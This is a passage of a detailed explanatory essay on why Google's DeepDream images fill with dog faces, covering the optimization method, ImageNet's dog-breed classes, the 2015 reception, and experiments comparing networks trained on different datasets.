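# Why DeepDream images are full of dog faces: ImageNet's classes and what the network learned

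## How DeepDream makes an image, and what people saw in the results

DeepDream is a program that alters a picture so that a trained image classifier responds to it more strongly. Alexander Mordvintsev, an engineer at Google, wrote the first version in May 2015, and Google released code for it that July. Its best-known pictures start as ordinary photographs of clouds, food or people and end up crowded with dog faces, eyes and fur. People usually attribute the dogs to the classifier's training, because about 120 of the 1,000 categories it had to tell apart were dog breeds. The look of the pictures also depends on how the program alters a photograph and on its default settings.

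### The classifier

An image classifier takes in a picture as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), and outputs a probability for each category, or class, on a fixed list. The classifier behind the first DeepDream pictures was GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes it as a network 22 layers deep. It set a new record in that year's ImageNet challenge. The challenge uses ImageNet-1k, a 1,000-class subset of ImageNet, which is a very large collection of labelled photographs.

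A layer is a stage of processing that combines the numbers from the stage before and passes on the results. Each layer consists of units, or channels, and each unit checks every position in the image for the same pattern. It gives a number for each position, its activation, which is high where the pattern is present and low or zero where it is absent. According to *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), the blog post that introduced the DeepDream method to the public, early layers respond to edges and corners, middle layers to components such as a door or a leaf, and the last few to whole buildings or trees.

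The network learns these patterns from labelled photographs. Its weights, which are millions of adjustable numbers, set how much each value in one layer counts towards each value in the next. During training, a program runs a photograph through the network, compares the output with the correct label, and calculates how a small increase in each weight would change the error. These rates of change make up the gradient. The program then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process with over a million photographs. A unit might come to respond to pointed snouts, for example, because doing so helped to separate the classes.

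DeepDream uses the same method as training, but it takes the derivative with respect to the pixels instead of the weights, as Evans (2019) explains in *Sensory Optimization*. The weights stay fixed and the image changes.

DeepDream is a form of feature visualization, which means making an image by optimization to show what some part of a network responds to. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) lists the possible targets: a unit at one position, a unit across the whole image, an entire layer, or the output for a class. With a class as the target, the user decides what will appear. *Inceptionism* has an example that starts from random noise and produces bananas, provided the program also keeps neighbouring pixels correlated, as they are in natural photographs. DeepDream's target is a whole layer, so the user never names an object, and nobody requested the dogs that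 appeared in the 2015 pictures.

### From photograph to dream

Google published its code as a notebook, a document that mixes text with runnable code. Jovian's *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* is a copy of it, and the procedure goes like this:

1. The user picks a photograph and a layer. The default layer is "inception_4c/output", which sits about halfway up GoogLeNet.
2. The program shifts the image by a random amount, up to 32 pixels each way, and runs it forward through the network as far as the chosen layer.
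3. It calculates, for every pixel value, how much the layer's overall response would grow if that value rose slightly.
4. It adds this gradient to the image, scaled so that pixel values change by 1.5 on average (they run from 0 to 255), and undoes the shift.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 ten times, then moves on to a larger version of the image.

By default, the program works on the image at four sizes, called octaves in the notebook, each 1.4 times as large as the one before. The notebook's example is a photograph of the sky, 1,024 pixels wide and 575 high. The program starts with a version about 373 pixels wide and takes ten steps. It then enlarges only the detail it has added, lays that over the next larger version of the original, and takes ten more steps, repeating this up to full size for a total of forty steps.

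A unit in the network responds to patterns of a roughly fixed size in pixels, so a dog's head that forms in the small version of the image takes up a large part of the scene. Later rounds, at larger sizes, add smaller heads in and around it. Miller's *DeepDream*, adapted from his book on art and machines, describes large and small creatures appearing in the same picture and giving it a fractal look.

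Recognizable pictures depend on techniques like the random shift. Olah and colleagues found that unrestrained optimization mostly fills an image with fine-grained noise that activates the network strongly but means nothing to a person. They credit the 2015 work with introducing both the shifting and the use of multiple sizes. Of all the changes that would raise a layer's activations, DeepDream therefore favours those that survive small shifts and make sense at several scales.

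An optional last stage turns the picture into a film. The program enlarges the finished image by about 5 percent, feeds it back in, and repeats this a hundred times. After a while the original photograph no longer matters, and random noise would have worked as well. According to the notebook, some patterns appear more often than others, which is "suggestive of basins of attraction", meaning that many different starting points lead to the same few results.

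### Why strong responses grow

The "overall response" in step 3 has an exact definition. Write aᵢ for the activation of one unit at one position. The quantity that DeepDream increases is half the sum of the squares over the whole layer:

L = ½ Σ aᵢ²

The derivative of ½aᵢ² is simply aᵢ. By the chain rule, the push on a pixel value x is therefore

∂L/∂x = Σ aᵢ · (∂aᵢ/∂x)

Each term has two factors. The second is the sensitivity, how much that activation would change if the pixel changed. The first is the activation itself, which acts as a weight, so a unit that already responds at 10 has ten times the say of a unit that responds at 1, and a unit at zero has none. In the released code this takes a single line, which copies the layer's activations into the place where the gradient belongs. (The notebook's text speaks of the "L2 norm", the square root of the sum of squares. Its gradient points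 the same way, and the scaling in step 4 removes the difference in length.)

Mordvintsev and colleagues described DeepDream's method in plain terms as telling the network, "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!" If a cloud slightly resembles a bird, the units that detect birds respond a little, and the program changes the pixels to raise that response. On the next pass, those units respond more strongly and have a greater effect on how the pixels change.

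The formula also allows many moderate responses to outweigh one strong response. In a toy example with invented numbers, a patch of cloud gives three dog units an activation of 2 each and one building unit an activation of 3. One small change to the pixels would raise all three dog units, a different change would raise the building unit, and all the sensitivities equal 1. The push towards the dog change is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, and the push towards the building change is 3. The patch therefore moves twice as far towards a dog, although the building unit had the strongest single activation. If every step moves the image by a tenth of the push, the dog activations grow by 30 percent a step and the building activation by 10 percent. After three steps, the dog units are at about 4.4 and the building unit is at about 4.0. A single dog unit starting at 2 would also grow by only 10 percent a step, so it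 would stay below the building unit.

All of this assumes that the three dog units respond to the same change in the pixels. That seems plausible for units that react to snouts, fur or dark round eyes, since most breeds share these features. But arithmetic alone can't establish that GoogLeNet has such a surplus of dog units, so one has to count them inside the network.

Not every program called DeepDream uses this objective, so two pictures with that label may come from somewhat different calculations. TensorFlow's *DeepDream* tutorial increases the mean activation of two layers in a later network, InceptionV3. It doesn't square the activations, so every activation within a layer carries equal weight, however strong it is. In the toy example, the pushes would be 3 to 1 instead of 6 to 3, which makes the number of dog units matter even more. The tutorial's demonstration picture is a photograph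 of a labrador, so it is a poor test of whether DeepDream adds dogs to pictures that have none. A CoCalc notebook for Keras, another software library, does use the square and combines four layers, with more weight on the deeper ones.

Every variant produces a lopsided sample of what a layer encodes. McCaig, DiPaola and Gabora (2016), in *Deep Convolutional Networks as Models of Generalization and Blending Within Visual Creativity*, ran the squared version on several layers of GoogLeNet and noticed what they call "layer bias". Each layer tends to settle into one regime of strong activation, so the output does not show the full range of shapes and textures that the layer could represent. A picture full of dog faces is therefore good evidence that dog features are easy to reach and strengthen from that layer, but weak evidence about how much else the layer encodes, because features that are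 strengthened less leave hardly any trace in the picture.

### The choice of layer and of photograph

Dogs do not appear at every depth of the network. Low layers produce strokes and simple ornament. In the notebook's example, the layer "inception_3b/5x5_reduce" gives the sky an impressionist texture. *Convolutional neural networks applied to modification of images* (2024) tested the layers of InceptionV3 one at a time on a picture of the Aztec sun stone. One layer filled the carving with spheres, which became animal eyes in later layers. In *Deepdream prototypes* (2015), the artist Gene Kogan reports that a low layer of the released network produced bowls shaped like chalices. Anyone who ran the code unchanged used the default layer, which is in the range where eyes, snouts and fur form.

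The photograph matters too, mostly at the beginning, because features grow from places that already contain a trace of them. *Inceptionism* reports that horizons tend to fill with towers and pagodas, rocks and trees turn into buildings, and birds and insects appear among leaves. McCaig and colleagues saw the same effect on a smaller scale in a portrait, where a layer that responds strongly to circles and arcs added them around the eyes, following curves already in the face. In the picture of meatballs that Evans reproduces, the altered version looks much like the original from a distance, but close up the meatballs are dog heads. The photograph's influence fades with more steps, and McCaig and colleagues found that strongly activating features eventually replace every region, even where the photograph had no trace of them.

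The notebook also lets users steer the program by supplying a second picture as a guide. The program then strengthens the features in the first image that best match those in the guide. Dogs sometimes appeared even so. When McCaig and colleagues used a bee as the guide for a human face, the result had yellow fuzz, dark eyes and dangling legs, but it also included a dog. They attributed this mix of human, bee and dog to the training pictures.

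### The summer of 2015

Mordvintsev told Jason Bailey, who runs a blog on art and data, that he woke from a nightmare and at two in the morning tried an experiment he had been considering for some time. He wanted a network to raise a photograph's resolution by adding realistic detail. Miller dates that night to May 18, but *DeepDream Creator Unveils Very First Images After Three Years* (Bailey, 2019) includes a picture dated May 16, so the exact day is uncertain. In Miller's account, the first trial used a photograph of a cat and a beagle, and Mordvintsev fed in only the part with the cat. The network unexpectedly added extra eyes to the cat's head and haunches, and canine features all over its body.

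The public saw the pictures before the explanation. An anonymous image appeared on Reddit with a caption claiming that a computer had made it "on its own", and Vice described a jumble of squirrels, slugs, dogs, tiny horse legs, houses, cars and many eyes. Google's blog post followed in mid-June. In one example, a photograph of clouds, the engineers named four of the creatures that had formed: "Admiral Dog", "Pig-Snail", "Camel-Bird" and "Dog-Fish". The post attributed them to a network trained mostly on images of animals. It had 2,324 comments when KQED, a Californian broadcaster, reported on it.

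On July 1 the same engineers released the code. In *DeepDream*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) invited people to choose their own layers, iterations and zoom, to plug in other networks, and to post the results under the tag #deepdream. The software was hard to install, and websites soon appeared that ran it on photographs people uploaded. In *Deepdream/Inceptionism*, Tyka (2015) listed seven within weeks, along with an app for Macs. One site let users choose between "a nap" and "a night's sleep", which set how long the image stayed in the loop.

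The pictures that spread were very similar. Kill Screen, a magazine about games and culture, complained of dogs, slugs and eyes everywhere, and described a sleeping cat whose paws and face had turned into dogs. It also found an exception, in which a government building had become a heap of coloured cars. People used the name "puppyslug" for the typical creature, which had a boneless body with a dog's face at one or both ends.

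Viewers supplied some of what they saw in DeepDream images. Pareidolia is seeing a face, an animal or some other meaningful thing in a pattern that does not contain it, such as a face on the moon. Writers often apply the word to DeepDream itself, by analogy, but the artist Memo Akten applied it to the audience. In *Journey through the layers of the mind* (2015), he argues that there is no such thing as a puppyslug, only noise with a particular distribution onto which viewers project what they know. His argument is plausible for the creature as a whole, since ImageNet-1k has classes for slugs and for dogs but none for a cross between the two. It is less convincing for the dog's face, because people who find things in clouds and craters very often find human faces, and viewers' habits alone would not fill picture after picture with snouts and fur.

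Puppyslugs also kept appearing in images made from thousands of different photographs for a more mundane reason. Samim Winiger, a programmer who made some of the early DeepDream videos, pointed out in Business Insider's *Google released their AI dream code* that most people posting under the tag were using the same network, although many others existed.

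## The training data: 120 dog breeds among 1,000 classes

The GoogLeNet that most people used for DeepDream was trained on photographs from ImageNet-1k. Three years before DeepDream, the organizers of the ImageNet challenge replaced 90 of its 1,000 classes with dog breeds.

### How the list came about

ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a tree, from broad words such as "animal" to narrow ones such as "whippet". Its makers searched the web for pictures of each noun, using variants such as "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", and paid online workers to confirm what the pictures showed. By 2014 they had covered 21,841 categories. The challenge uses a much shorter list, and *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how that list changed. In 2010 the organizers drew 1,000 classes at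 random and then removed the obscure ones by hand. In 2011 they changed 321 classes, partly because entrants now also had to draw a box around the object, which is hard to do for "New Zealand beach". In 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test fine-grained classification, the task of telling apart classes that look alike. GoogLeNet was trained on that version two years later.

The organizers also required that no class be an ancestor of another in WordNet's tree, so a list that includes "beagle" can't include "dog". ImageNet-1k therefore has no single class for all dogs, as the older PASCAL VOC contest did, and a network trained on it has to classify dogs by breed.

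The swap came with a trial task, which ImageNet (2012) announced in May 2012 as "fine-grained classification on 120 dog sub-classes!" Entrants received photographs with a box around each dog and had to give a confidence score for each breed. The organizers' slides, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2012* (Deng, Berg and colleagues, 2012), show results from three teams. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.79 for the Leonberg and 0.03 for the soft-coated wheaten terrier. Fine-grained classification moved to a separate contest the next year, but the dog breeds stayed in the main challenge's list of classes.

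### Why dogs

Russakovsky and colleagues explain why the organizers wanted similar classes, but not why they chose dogs rather than, say, birds or cars. The organizers probably chose dogs because they already had a dog dataset, Stanford Dogs, which Khosla, Jayadevaprakash and colleagues describe in *Novel Dataset for Fine-Grained Image Categorization*. It had 120 classes, and its pictures came from ImageNet. Two of its four makers, Aditya Khosla and Fei-Fei Li, were among the organizers of the 2012 challenge, and Russakovsky and colleagues cite the dataset as the source for the trial task.

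Khosla and colleagues had technical reasons for choosing dogs. Breeds differ little from one another. A basset hound and a bloodhound have similar faces but different colours, while the face distinguishes a Japanese spaniel from a papillon, which is similar in colour. Dogs of the same breed also vary a great deal in age, pose and haircut, and some wear clothes. The dataset had about 180 pictures per class, compared with 30 in a rival dataset of 200 bird species.

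WordNet also made dogs an easy choice, because its branch for "dog" is 25 times as large as its branch for "cat" (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, *BREEDS*, 2020).

Other explanations are guesses. The digital art organization Rhizome (July 2015) suggested that dogs might have made ImageNet more appealing to the general public. In *Hallucinating canines*, Hawranke and Scherffig propose that the designers wanted some cuteness in a very technical contest, and that kennel clubs have standardized breeds so thoroughly that they make unusually clean categories. The point about standardization is reasonable, though the variation within breeds that Khosla and colleagues stress counts somewhat against it. Hertzmann (2020), in *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies*, rejects the cuteness explanation and leaves the matter open: "For whatever reason, they chose dogs." Alex Berg, one of the 2012 organizers, read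 a draft of that essay and apparently didn't supply a better explanation.

### Counting the dogs

The full list of classes in ImageNet's *1000 synsets for Task 2 (same as in ILSVRC2012)* includes 118 classes of domestic dog, slightly fewer than the usual figure of 120. *L-WISE* (2024), which had people sort ImageNet animals into basic kinds, uses the same 118, along with five classes of house cat. The list also includes three wild dogs: the dingo, the dhole and the African hunting dog. The 2012 list replaced 90 earlier classes with 89 breeds and the dhole, which roughly quadrupled the number of breeds, from 29 to 118.

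The trial task's 120 classes weren't all breeds either. Slides by Deng and colleagues list the African hunting dog and the dhole, both wild species, among its "easiest dogs". The same slides give 130 classes of "canine", but reaching that total requires adding the wolves, the coyote, the foxes and the hyena, which is not a canine.

People disagree about whether ImageNet-1k is balanced because "balanced" can refer to the number of images per class or to the choice of classes. The number of images per class is fairly even. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, each class in the 2012 set has between 732 and 1,300 training images, and *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) reports that almost all of them have exactly 1,300. The choice of classes favors dogs. If the 120 dog classes are average in size, they hold about 154,000 of the 1,281,167 images, or 12 percent.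 (With 118 classes, it is about 151,000.) The share of images with a dog in them is probably a little higher, because the list also includes "dogsled" and "muzzle". In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) call the class distribution distorted and ask whether it reflects human experience as a whole or the perspective of dog owners.

Hawranke and Scherffig mix up the two senses. They write that five of the ten classes with the most images are dogs, led by the Yorkshire terrier, citing a post on a question-and-answer site. But the 2012 set has no meaningful top ten, because hundreds of classes tie at the maximum of 1,300 images. Their claim may be true of an older or larger collection. The biggest class in the 2010 challenge had 3,047 images, and *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017) gives the same number for the biggest class in all of ImageNet.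 The Yorkshire terrier was on the list before 2012, so it could be that class. But GoogLeNet trained on the later set, where no breed had more images than a typical class such as teapot or volcano.

### Who blamed the breeds

In the first public explanation, a Google post, Mordvintsev and colleagues wrote that their network had been trained "mostly on images of animals". They didn't mention breeds, and the description is wrong for ImageNet-1k. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) sorts the 1,000 classes into groups, and 398 of them are animals: 130 canines, 88 other mammals, 59 birds, 60 reptiles, fish and amphibians, and 61 invertebrates. Since the classes are about equal in size, animals also make up about 40 percent of the images. More than half of the classes are manufactured objects. The post doesn't name the dataset behind its cloud pictures, so Mordvintsev and colleagues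 may have meant another network, but the phrase doesn't fit the one they released two weeks later.

Rhizome's article, *Why Is Deep Dream Turning the World into a Doggy Monster Hellscape?*, credits a Reddit user called emptv with pointing out, within days of the code's release, that the network was trained on ImageNet, which contained many sets of dog pictures. Rhizome then found the 2012 announcement of the trial task and concluded that the extra dogs had come from there. This was nearly right, but the trial task used only about 200 training pictures per breed, and the dogs reached GoogLeNet through the 90 classes that the organizers swapped on the main list. Rhizome also thought the training set contained no humans, but it has three classes of people (groom, baseball player and scuba diver), and Khosla and colleagues mention that many dog photographs have people in them.

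Hertzmann gave the fullest popular version of the explanation in 2020. He attributes it to a co-author of ImageNet, whom he doesn't name, and says that someone who saw dogs 12 percent of the time their eyes were open would have dogs on the brain too. This argument is about how often the network saw dogs. Hawranke and Scherffig add that the network had to learn whatever distinguishes a Yorkshire terrier from other dogs. The two arguments often appear together as if they were one, but they describe different ways a class list can shape a network.

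### Frequency

If 12 percent of the training photographs show dogs, roughly one in eight adjustments to the weights comes from a photograph of a dog, and a unit that responds to snouts is repeatedly useful.

Dogs are not the largest group of classes. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* counts 172 classes of devices, and Deng and colleagues count 358 under the broader heading "instrument". Devices therefore take up more of the training set than dogs do, yet DeepDream images in 2015 were not known for being full of stopwatches and hair dryers. Hertzmann's sensible explanation is that household objects don't look alike. All birds have eyes and beaks, while a soccer ball, a saxophone and an umbrella have little in common. If he is right, what matters is how often the same visible part appears in the training images, and the parts that dogs share appear very often. This makes the frequency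 argument more plausible, but it also means that dogs' 12 percent share of the classes can't explain the dog faces on its own.

### Discrimination

Some arithmetic shows how much of the network's task consists of telling breeds apart. The usual training error for a classifier is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The unit is the nat, and the error is zero when the network is certain and right. Suppose that all 1,000 classes are equally common. A network that knows nothing gives each class a probability of 1/1,000, and its error is

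ln 1000 = 6.91 nats.

Now suppose that it can recognize a dog but has no idea of the breed. On a dog photograph it spreads its bets evenly over 120 classes, and the error is

ln 120 = 4.79 nats.

Recognizing that a photograph shows a dog removes 2.12 of the original 6.91 nats of uncertainty, and naming the breed would remove the remaining 4.79, which is most of the total. But only 12 percent of the photographs show dogs, so averaged over the whole training set, the breeds account for 0.12 × 4.79 = 0.57 nats, or about 8 percent of the original 6.91.

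The same sum works for any family of n classes, which contributes (n/1000) × ln n:

| Family | Classes | Error left if the network knows only the family (nats, averaged over all images) | Share of 6.91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House cats | 5 | 0.008 | 0.1% |
| Birds | 59 | 0.24 | 3.5% |
| Dogs | 120 | 0.57 | 8.3% |
| Devices | 172 | 0.89 | 12.8% |

The error grows faster than the number of classes. Dogs have 24 times as many classes as house cats, but about 70 times as much error depends on telling those classes apart. The formula still gives a higher figure for devices than for dogs, because it doesn't account for how hard the members of a family are to distinguish. Fairly crude features can separate an hourglass from an electric fan, since their outlines differ. The Norfolk terrier and the Norwich terrier, which are also on the list, are much harder to tell apart.

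This difference in difficulty suggests that the pressure to learn breed features grows during training. A photograph that the network already labels correctly and confidently produces almost no gradient, so the adjustments come mainly from the photographs it still gets wrong. If the network removed 90 percent of all the other error but learned nothing about breeds, the other error would fall from 6.33 nats to 0.63, while the breed error would stay at 0.57. Breeds' share of the total error would rise from 8 percent to nearly half. These figures are invented, and a real network would learn something about breeds along the way. The argument rests on reasoning about how the error behaves, not on measurements of GoogLeNet during training.

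Studies of trained networks offer some support. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) found that classifiers' mistakes cluster by WordNet family even though training didn't use WordNet's tree, as one would expect if the family is easier for a network to identify than the member. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) sorted the errors of 962 models by type. Confusions between very similar classes explained up to 88 percent of the errors on living things, after allowing for pictures that deserve several labels, and up to 50 percent on manufactured objects. But the 88 percent figure covers all organisms, not only dogs, and errors that remain after training don't show which features the network built while it was learning.

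Dog breeds were clearly not the only hard thing left to learn. Deng and colleagues list the ten classes with the highest error in the main 2012 contest, which include the ladle, the hatchet and the spatula but no dogs. The scoring partly explains the absence of dogs, since entrants had five guesses per picture and could name five different terriers.

If the need to tell breeds apart shaped GoogLeNet, it probably did so through dogs' heads. Rhizome quotes one of the 2012 teams, which built its system around a dog-head detector because dogs' bodies bend too much to find reliably. A network trained to make the same distinctions might develop many units for muzzles, ears and coats, whereas the number of dog photographs alone might produce only a few good general-purpose dog detectors. DeepDream favours many units that respond together, so the need to tell breeds apart would account more naturally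 for the surplus of dog units that the explanation requires. The class list can't settle the question, because the 2012 swap added dog photographs and dog labels at the same time. Separating the two effects would require training a network on the same photographs with every breed labelled simply "dog".

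## Comparing networks trained on different pictures

If the dogs come from the training photographs, a network of the same design trained on other photographs should produce something other than dogs. Google's engineers had such a network in June 2015, and it produced buildings.

### Dreams of places and cars

The network was a GoogLeNet trained on Places, an MIT dataset of photographs labelled by type of scene. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2016) describe how they built the dataset. They took a list of scene types from an earlier project, which had collected words that could complete the phrase "I am in a place". They searched the web for each type together with 696 common adjectives, such as "messy" and "sunny", and paid online workers to discard the pictures that didn't fit. Places205, the version used for the 2015 pictures, has 2,448,873 training images in 205 classes, which is almost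 twice as many images as ImageNet-1k in about a fifth as many classes. A later version, Places365, has 365 classes. Neither version has any animal classes.

*Inceptionism* includes six pictures that Mordvintsev and colleagues made by starting this network from random noise and zooming in between rounds. The pictures filled with arches, buildings and landscapes, even though there was no starting photograph to suggest them. Evans later described the contrast in general terms, saying that ImageNet training gives "a preponderance of dogs", while Places training gives arches and windows. He attributes the difference to what each network had to learn to tell apart, which for ImageNet includes 120 dog breeds.

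The Places network also added scenery and buildings to photographs, which were the starting point for most of the famous dog pictures, so the noise is unlikely to explain even part of the difference. When Mordvintsev and colleagues released their code, they illustrated it with a photograph of rocky terrain that the Places network had turned into a fantastic landscape. A comic blog post, *Introducing DeepDream Architect* (2015), tried both networks on the same view of Columbus Circle in New York. By the blogger's account, the Places network added small houses, trees and grass in the streets, while the ImageNet network added "giant dogbirds" and eyes. The blogger used different layers and settings for the two networks, so this is only a rough comparison.

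Tyka linked to a side-by-side comparison of the ImageNet network, the Places network and one trained on CompCars, a dataset of car photographs. In *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies*, Hertzmann reproduces dreams of places and cars and finds them interesting but less powerful than the dogs. He suspects that DeepDream might not have caught on if it had made only "mutant cars or buildings". If he is right, the pictures that spread in 2015 are a biased sample, because people were more likely to share images of dogs than of buildings or cars.

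The Places dreams were made with the same program and network design as the ImageNet dreams, so the difference in subject matter, including the dogs, must come from the training set.

These comparisons don't show which property of the training set is responsible for the dogs. Replacing ImageNet-1k with Places205 changes the photographs, the labels, the number of classes and the number of images per class, which rises from at most 1,300 to between 5,000 and 15,000. Places has no breeds to tell apart, but it also has far fewer close-ups of animals of any kind. If ImageNet-1k had kept its 40 percent share of animals but had no more breeds of dog than of cat, the Places network would still have produced arches, and the contrast with ImageNet might have been between arches and assorted animals. The comparison therefore fits Evans's explanation and one based on the general share of animals equally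 well. The car network doesn't help either, since a network trained only on cars should produce cars whatever the labels are.

### Counting units instead of looking at dreams

The group behind Places also compared individual units inside the two kinds of network. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) trained one copy of AlexNet, an older and smaller classifier than GoogLeNet, on ImageNet-1k and another on Places205. For each unit, they collected the 60 image regions that activated it most strongly. Online workers then named the regions' common theme and marked the ones that didn't fit. In about 60 percent of units, more than three quarters of the regions matched the theme.

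In the last convolutional stage of the ImageNet network, 15 of the 256 units detected dogs, and several more detected dogs' legs, bodies or other parts. In the same stage of the Places network, 15 units detected buildings, 9 detected people and 6 detected lamps, each a different type of lamp. This is direct evidence of the surplus of dog units needed to explain DeepDream's dogs, although it comes from AlexNet, not the network DeepDream used. Fifteen units are only 6 percent of the stage, half of dogs' share of the training images, but DeepDream's squared objective can favor dogs even when most units detect other things.

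The two networks differ mainly in their later layers. The same team ran about 200,000 images through both, roughly half from ImageNet and half scenes, and picked the 100 images that activated each layer most. At an early layer, 55 of the ImageNet network's top 100 came from ImageNet, compared with 47 for the Places network. Near the output, the figures were 78 and 24. DeepDream images made from early layers should therefore look much the same whichever dataset the network was trained on.

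Zhou and colleagues also asked why a network has many units for one object and few for another, which bears on whether an object's frequency matters more than its usefulness for telling classes apart. They used a separate set of 8,220 fully labelled scene photographs to count how often each object appeared and how many scene types it was the best single clue for. The number of units per object in the Places network correlated more strongly with the number of scene types (0.84) than with frequency (0.54). Beds, for example, are a useful clue for bedrooms. When the team stripped bedroom photographs down to the least that the network still recognized as a bedroom, the bed remained in 87 percent of cases.

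This is the best evidence that usefulness for the task matters more than frequency, but applying it to dogs takes some extrapolation, because a dog detector alone can't tell two terrier breeds apart the way a bed detector can tell a bedroom from a kitchen. Frequency and usefulness are also related, since an object that rarely appears can't be much of a clue.

### Network Dissection

Asking workers about every unit is slow, so the group automated the job. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels mark exact regions of the image. For each unit, the method finds the positions where its activation is in its top 0.5 percent and treats these as the unit's guess at where some concept is. The score for a unit and a concept is the overlap between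 the guess M and the labelled region L, divided by the area that either of them covers:

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

IoU stands for "intersection over union", and both areas are totals over the whole collection. A unit counts as a detector if its best score is above 0.04, which is a low bar. If a unit marks 1,000 pixels, dogs cover 1,000 pixels in the collection, and 80 pixels are in both groups, the score is 80/1,920, or 0.042, and the unit counts as a dog detector.

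Bau and colleagues applied this method to AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG and ResNet, each trained from scratch on ImageNet or Places. The networks trained on Places detected more distinct concepts. But the measure counts fifteen dog units as one concept, so the totals don't show how many units respond to dogs under each training set. The 2014 count is more useful for that question. The ImageNet networks may have lower totals because more of their units duplicate concepts such as dogs. Bau and colleagues instead suggest that scene classifiers benefit from a wider range of detectors because a scene contains many objects. A GoogLeNet trained on Places365 even has a unit that responds to both horses and dogs, so a Places network can detect dogs and still produce arches in DeepDream images.

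The word "detector" overstates how selective the units in all of these counts are, and "fifteen dog units" is best read as fifteen units that favour dogs. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) examined the highest-scoring bus unit in each of three networks, including a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet and another trained on Places365. The units responded more strongly to buses on average, but they also responded to many other things, and none met the 75 percent standard of the 2014 study.

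In a follow-up experiment, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*) took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, continued its training on Places365, and tracked how individual units changed. In the last convolutional layer, 139 of the 256 units still detected the same concept. A unit for white dogs became a waterfall detector, and two other dog units became detectors for horses and cows, which appear in scene types such as pastures and corrals. When a network trained on Places was retrained on ImageNet, several units became dog detectors, including a former hair detector that switched early in the retraining. The new concept often resembled the old one in shape or texture, as a waterfall resembles white fur.

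So dog units appear or disappear when the training set changes, even within one network. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of two separately trained networks, but the photographs and labels changed together, so their effects can't be separated.

### Training without labels

Self-supervised networks come closer to separating the effect of the photographs from the effect of the labels. They learn from tasks that need no human labelling, such as colouring a grey photograph, reassembling a scrambled one or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. If seeing many dogs were enough to produce dog detectors, a self-supervised network trained on ImageNet's photographs should have them too.

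Bau and colleagues tested ten such networks, all based on AlexNet, and found many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. They suggest that units come to represent whatever the task requires. The colouring network, for example, had almost no colour detectors, because its input was grey. The shortage of object detectors counts against the simplest frequency argument. But the ten networks differed in their tasks and in the pictures they learned from, and self-supervised methods have improved a great deal since 2017. The result suggests that labels of some kind helped, but it doesn't show that breed labels are necessary, and a single label "dog" might have been enough.

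An object that appears often in the training pictures and helps predict the labels can get its own units, even if no label names it. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) examined a VGG network trained only on the scene labels of Places365 and found units for 51 kinds of object in its last convolutional layer. One of these units distinguished ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from its other classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 percent. Zhou and colleagues report that an ImageNet network has more units for people's heads than a Places network does, although ImageNet has hardly any classes of people.

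### Changing the labels

A few experiments kept most of the photographs and changed the classes. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) asked why their visualizations of some ImageNet classes showed a complete object while others, including many dogs, showed patches of texture. Their method searches for the picture that most activates a class output, using a second network trained to generate realistic images. They suspected the training photographs were responsible. Only 4 percent of the Irish terrier photographs showed what they considered a typical view of the whole animal, compared with 31 percent for table lamps and 49 percent for bramblings, a kind of finch.

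To test this, they split each of five classes (Irish terrier, tabby cat, hartebeest, school bus and cup) in two, with the typical views in one class and the rest in another. They then trained a network on the resulting 1,005 classes. The visualizations reflected the split. The class of typical Irish terriers produced dogs standing on their feet, while the class of remaining pictures produced images like the earlier patches.

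The experiment shows that redrawing the boundary between two classes can change what a visualization contains, even when the photographs come from the same pool. It also suggests that dreams contain faces and fur more often than whole dogs because few of the photographs show the whole animal. But Nguyen and colleagues also changed how common some kinds of photograph were. They took about 50 photographs, four percent of an ordinary class, and added altered copies to make about 1,300. And they visualized class outputs rather than a whole layer.

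A smaller experiment tests more directly how the classes a network must tell apart affect what it learns. *What do CNN neurons learn* (2020) used CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small photographs in ten classes, to train one network to tell dogs from cats and another to tell dogs from planes. When an image was changed to raise the "dog" output, the dog-and-cat network covered it with head-shaped patterns, while the dog-and-plane network produced a complete dog, with torso and legs. The suggested explanation is that dogs and cats have similar bodies, so the head is the best clue, while almost any part of a dog distinguishes it from a plane.

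Both networks had the same design and the same class of dog photographs, and only the other class differed. That fits the discrimination argument, since ImageNet's breeds are even more alike than cats and dogs. The evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from only two networks and the results were judged by eye.

### Merging or removing the dogs

Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016), in *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, trained a network without breed labels to test whether ImageNet's many similar classes, including dog breeds, explain why networks trained on it are so useful for other tasks. They kept all the photographs, merged the 1,000 classes into 127 broad ones by moving up WordNet's tree, and trained AlexNet again. On an object detection test, the score fell only from 58.3 to 55.5, compared with 41.3 for a network without ImageNet pretraining.

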